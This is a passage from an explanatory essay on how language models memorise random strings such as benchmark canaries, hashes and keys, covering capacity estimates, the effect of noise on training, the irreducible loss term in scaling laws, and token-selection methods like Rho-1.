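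jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that GPT-4-base and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduce the string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* adds Claude 3 Opus and two later models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. It also reports that Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company doesn't filter on canary strings, and uses other methods to remove benchmark questions.

The string must have been in these models' training data, but the BIG-bench tasks may not have been, because people have copied the string into other benchmarks and blog posts about evaluation. There is more direct evidence for GPT-4-base, which reproduced large portions of the code for four of 19 tasks.

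### How many copies it takes

In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) measured how quickly models learn a random string. They added the same string to the end of varying numbers of documents and trained models on 100 million tokens of text that included these documents. The loss on the string dropped quickly as the number of copies rose, then levelled off. Beyond 200 documents, further copies made the string only slightly easier to detect.

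The team then looked for hashes in the training data of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. They compared BLOOM's loss on SHA hashes from StackExchange with its loss on random strings of the same kind. A model that had never seen a hash should have about the same loss on it as on any other random string, so an unusually low loss is evidence that the hash was in the training data. The test reliably detected hashes that had occurred at least 90 times. The loss only has to be noticeably lower than on other strings, so the test can detect a hash even if the model can't recite it.

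Gradient descent seems to need far more than two occurrences to memorise a string, even though storing any string that occurs twice would reduce total description length. Storing a 128-bit hash once would save 128 bits each time it appears. Wei and colleagues found that the effect of repetition weakens as the training data grows, unless the model grows with it. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that earlier studies consistently found that larger models memorise more and can do so after fewer repetitions.

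### What a memorised string costs

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured storage capacity by training networks on random sequences, which could only be memorised. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The amount a network memorised is the entropy of the dataset minus the network's total loss on it. As the dataset grew, this amount rose to a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones doubled the size of the weights but raised the average ceiling only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

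These networks had at most 20 million parameters. They trained for a million steps with 2,048 sequences per step, so each sequence in a dataset of four million came up about 500 times. Morris and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because gradient descent may miss better ways to store the data.

Other measurements are lower. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on invented biographies and counted the facts they stored. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured how well its own family of transformers memorised random labels. The last column of the table shows 128 million bits, the size of a million random 128-bit answers, divided by each estimate.

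| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Parameters for a million answers |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random tokens | 3.6 | 36 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 64 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 128 million |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | 0.785 | 163 million |

Even 163 million parameters are less than 0.2% of a 100-billion-parameter model. Common passwords would take less capacity to memorise than random keys, since a password from a list of ten million has at most about 23 bits of entropy.

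However, a model can memorise only a small part of what it reads. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. A model that had memorised a million hashed keys would still have a loss of 128 bits on a new one.

### What random strings crowd out

Memorising random strings, or failing to, could hold back the learning of useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with a mixture in which one eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies and the rest from junk biographies of 100 million other people. When each useful biography appeared 100 times, the networks stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge than they did without the junk. With longer training, in which each useful biography appeared 1,000 times, they stored only 1.3 times less than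 networks that had seen each one 100 times without junk.

The junk slowed the learning of everything else. It did not use up the networks' capacity, because they learnt almost none of it. With 200,000 useful biographies in the mixture, each junk person appeared only 0.2 times on average. When the junk repeatedly described only 1,000 people, it did no harm.

A special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the damage from 20-fold to twofold. Without it, the useful and junk biographies looked alike, so a network could not favour the useful ones. Hashes are much easier to recognise, and they make up far less than seven eighths of any ordinary training set. They probably crowd out much less than the junk biographies did, although nobody seems to have run the same experiment with hashes.

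Noise that comes without warning also has a limited effect on the loss. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, found that random noise raised the loss by much less than its share of the text. One reason is that allowing for noise adds little to the loss on clean tokens. If a tenth of all tokens are random and their positions can't be predicted from the context, the best predictor reserves a tenth of its probability for noise, which raises its loss on a clean token by at most log2(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits. Ru and colleagues warn, however, that noise may harm performance on other tasks even when the loss barely changes.

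Learning useful text can also leave a model with less capacity to memorise random strings. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that structured knowledge takes up so much of a model's capacity that the room left for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count. If so, memorising a million hashed keys would need a far larger model than the table suggests.

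The shift to memorising random facts can be sudden, as the title of *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) indicates. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) explains that the mixing ratio changes how much each unit of capacity can reduce the loss. A small increase in how often the random facts appear can therefore make them worth storing.

### The constant in scaling laws

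Tokens that a model can neither memorise nor predict keep their loss however large the model becomes. Their loss contributes to a constant in scaling laws, the formulas that researchers fit to the losses of many training runs. The best-known formula comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who used it to design a model called Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

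Here L is the average loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and leave E, often called the irreducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues put E at 1.69 in natural-logarithm units, or about 2.4 bits per token. According to *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026), they took E to be the entropy of natural text.

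*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the floor as the loss of an ideal predictor. It starts from the identity that a model's loss equals the Shannon entropy of the text plus a term for how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. If that term vanished as models grew, the floor E would equal the Shannon entropy.

For some text the second term doesn't vanish. When a random key is printed after its hash, this term makes up practically all of the 128-bit loss on the key. A curve fitted to the total loss can't separate the term from the entropy, so those bits end up in E. E can even exceed the time-bounded entropy, because the 256 bits of a hash printed after its plaintext also count towards E if no trained network learns to compute the function.

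A fitted constant can be above zero even when the true limit is known to be zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studies networks that reconstruct a language model's internal activity from a small number of active units. A large enough autoencoder could reconstruct that activity perfectly, so the researchers expected no irreducible term, but the formula fitted much worse without one.

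"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" suggests that parts of a model's internal activations may have little structure, so the loss on them falls very slowly as the autoencoder grows. On pure noise, the loss fell with an exponent of about 0.04, compared with 0.26 on real activations from GPT-2. Halving the loss takes an autoencoder about 14 times larger at an exponent of 0.26, and about 33 million (2^25) times larger at 0.04. Over any range of sizes that researchers can test, a loss falling that slowly looks constant.

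The estimated loss floor also depends on the formula used. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models trained on computer code. The Chinchilla formula gave a substantial floor, and the Farseer formula gave one near zero. The paper favours Farseer because a long enough opening is usually unique and so has only one continuation in the data. But a unique continuation can be memorised without being predictable. A new random 128-bit key also follows a unique opening in its file, yet a model that hasn't seen the file has a loss of 128 bits on it.

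Leaving the constant out isn't a good alternative. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that doing so changes the exponent fitted to six Pythia models by nearly a factor of two and makes the fit much worse.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates an irreducible loss of 0.593 bits per byte from publicly released models. Kimi-K2-Base had the lowest loss of these models under the same conditions, at 0.638. If the extrapolation is right, larger models of the same kind could lower that loss by at most 7%.

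### How much text is infeasible to predict

Nobody seems to have measured what share of training text consists of hashes, keys and other random identifiers. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, where they searched public training sets for hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency addresses. They found them in every set they examined, most often in code and programming discussions. SHA-1 and MD5 hashes were the most common.

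The team found 293 identifiers in the validation and test sets of the Pile, which together make up about 0.2% of that public collection of about 890 gigabytes. At around 40 characters each, the identifiers would account for about seven in every million characters in the two sets. This is a very rough lower bound, since the search covered only certain formats.

Hashes may make up a much larger share of the text in unusual collections. *DarkBERT* (2023) describes a model trained on dark web pages, where most 64-character words were SHA-256 hashes, but it doesn't give their share of the text either.

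Even an exact count would not show how much of E comes from limited computation. Many hashes are checksums of files that the page doesn't include. If nothing else on the page determines the file, even a predictor with unlimited computation could not predict its checksum. Only strings that the preceding text determines, such as a key that comes after its own hash, raise E above the Shannon entropy.

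Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text and tracked its loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens. The loss stayed low on 51% of them, fell on 26%, rose on 12% and stayed high on 11%. The last group probably includes many inherently uncertain tokens, as the team suggests, but it may also include tokens that a larger model could predict, so 11% is not an estimate of how many tokens are infeasible to predict.

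### Choosing which tokens to train on

A high loss alone doesn't show whether a model can still learn to predict a token. Lin and colleagues therefore compare the model with a reference model trained on a small, carefully chosen dataset. For each token they compute

excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model.

Suppose the model in training and the reference model both have a loss of 4 bits on a character of a random key. The excess, which is the first model's loss minus the second's, is zero. It is also zero on an easy word that both models predict with a loss of 0.1 bits. But if the model in training has a loss of 5 bits on a step in a calculation and the reference model has a loss of only 2, the excess of 3 bits indicates that the step is learnable. Training then counts the loss only on the 60% or 70% of tokens with the highest excess, although the model still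 reads the others as context.

With this method, the 1.1-billion-parameter model averaged 38.1% on a set of mathematics and science tests, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same text. Some of the gain may come from the reference model's data, half a billion tokens of curated and synthetic mathematics, because that data determined which tokens the method chose. In a setting without such high-quality data, the average improvement was at most 3.3%.

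Excess loss can't separate infeasible tokens from those that are merely too hard for the reference model. If neither the reference model nor the model in training can multiply, the digits of a product have as little excess loss as the digits of a key. Tracking whether a token's loss is still falling has the same weakness. A method that skipped tokens whose loss had stopped falling would have discarded the output of the larger number generator, which Tao and Barkeshli's network learnt only after training on a smaller one.

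The fine-tuning method *ssToken* (2025) acknowledges the gains from reference models but calls for more practical and flexible approaches. *ESLM* (2025) concentrates on high-risk inputs, which would presumably always include a new random key. In a test with 5% of the labels corrupted, it still reached its target loss with less computation than ordinary training.

All of these methods act on a token's own loss, but a token also serves as context for later tokens. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, separated the two effects by corrupting 10% of the tokens only as prediction targets, only as context, or as both. Random replacements did more harm as targets, while plausible but wrong replacements, chosen by a small language model, did more harm as context. Skipping the loss on the plausible replacements did not reduce the damage, even when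 their exact positions were known, but marking them in the input undid about 40% of it.

A hash resembles the random replacements more than the plausible ones, so excluding it from the loss is probably the better remedy. Deleting the hash from the text as well would remove too much, because a model can copy a repeated string only if the first copy is still in the text.
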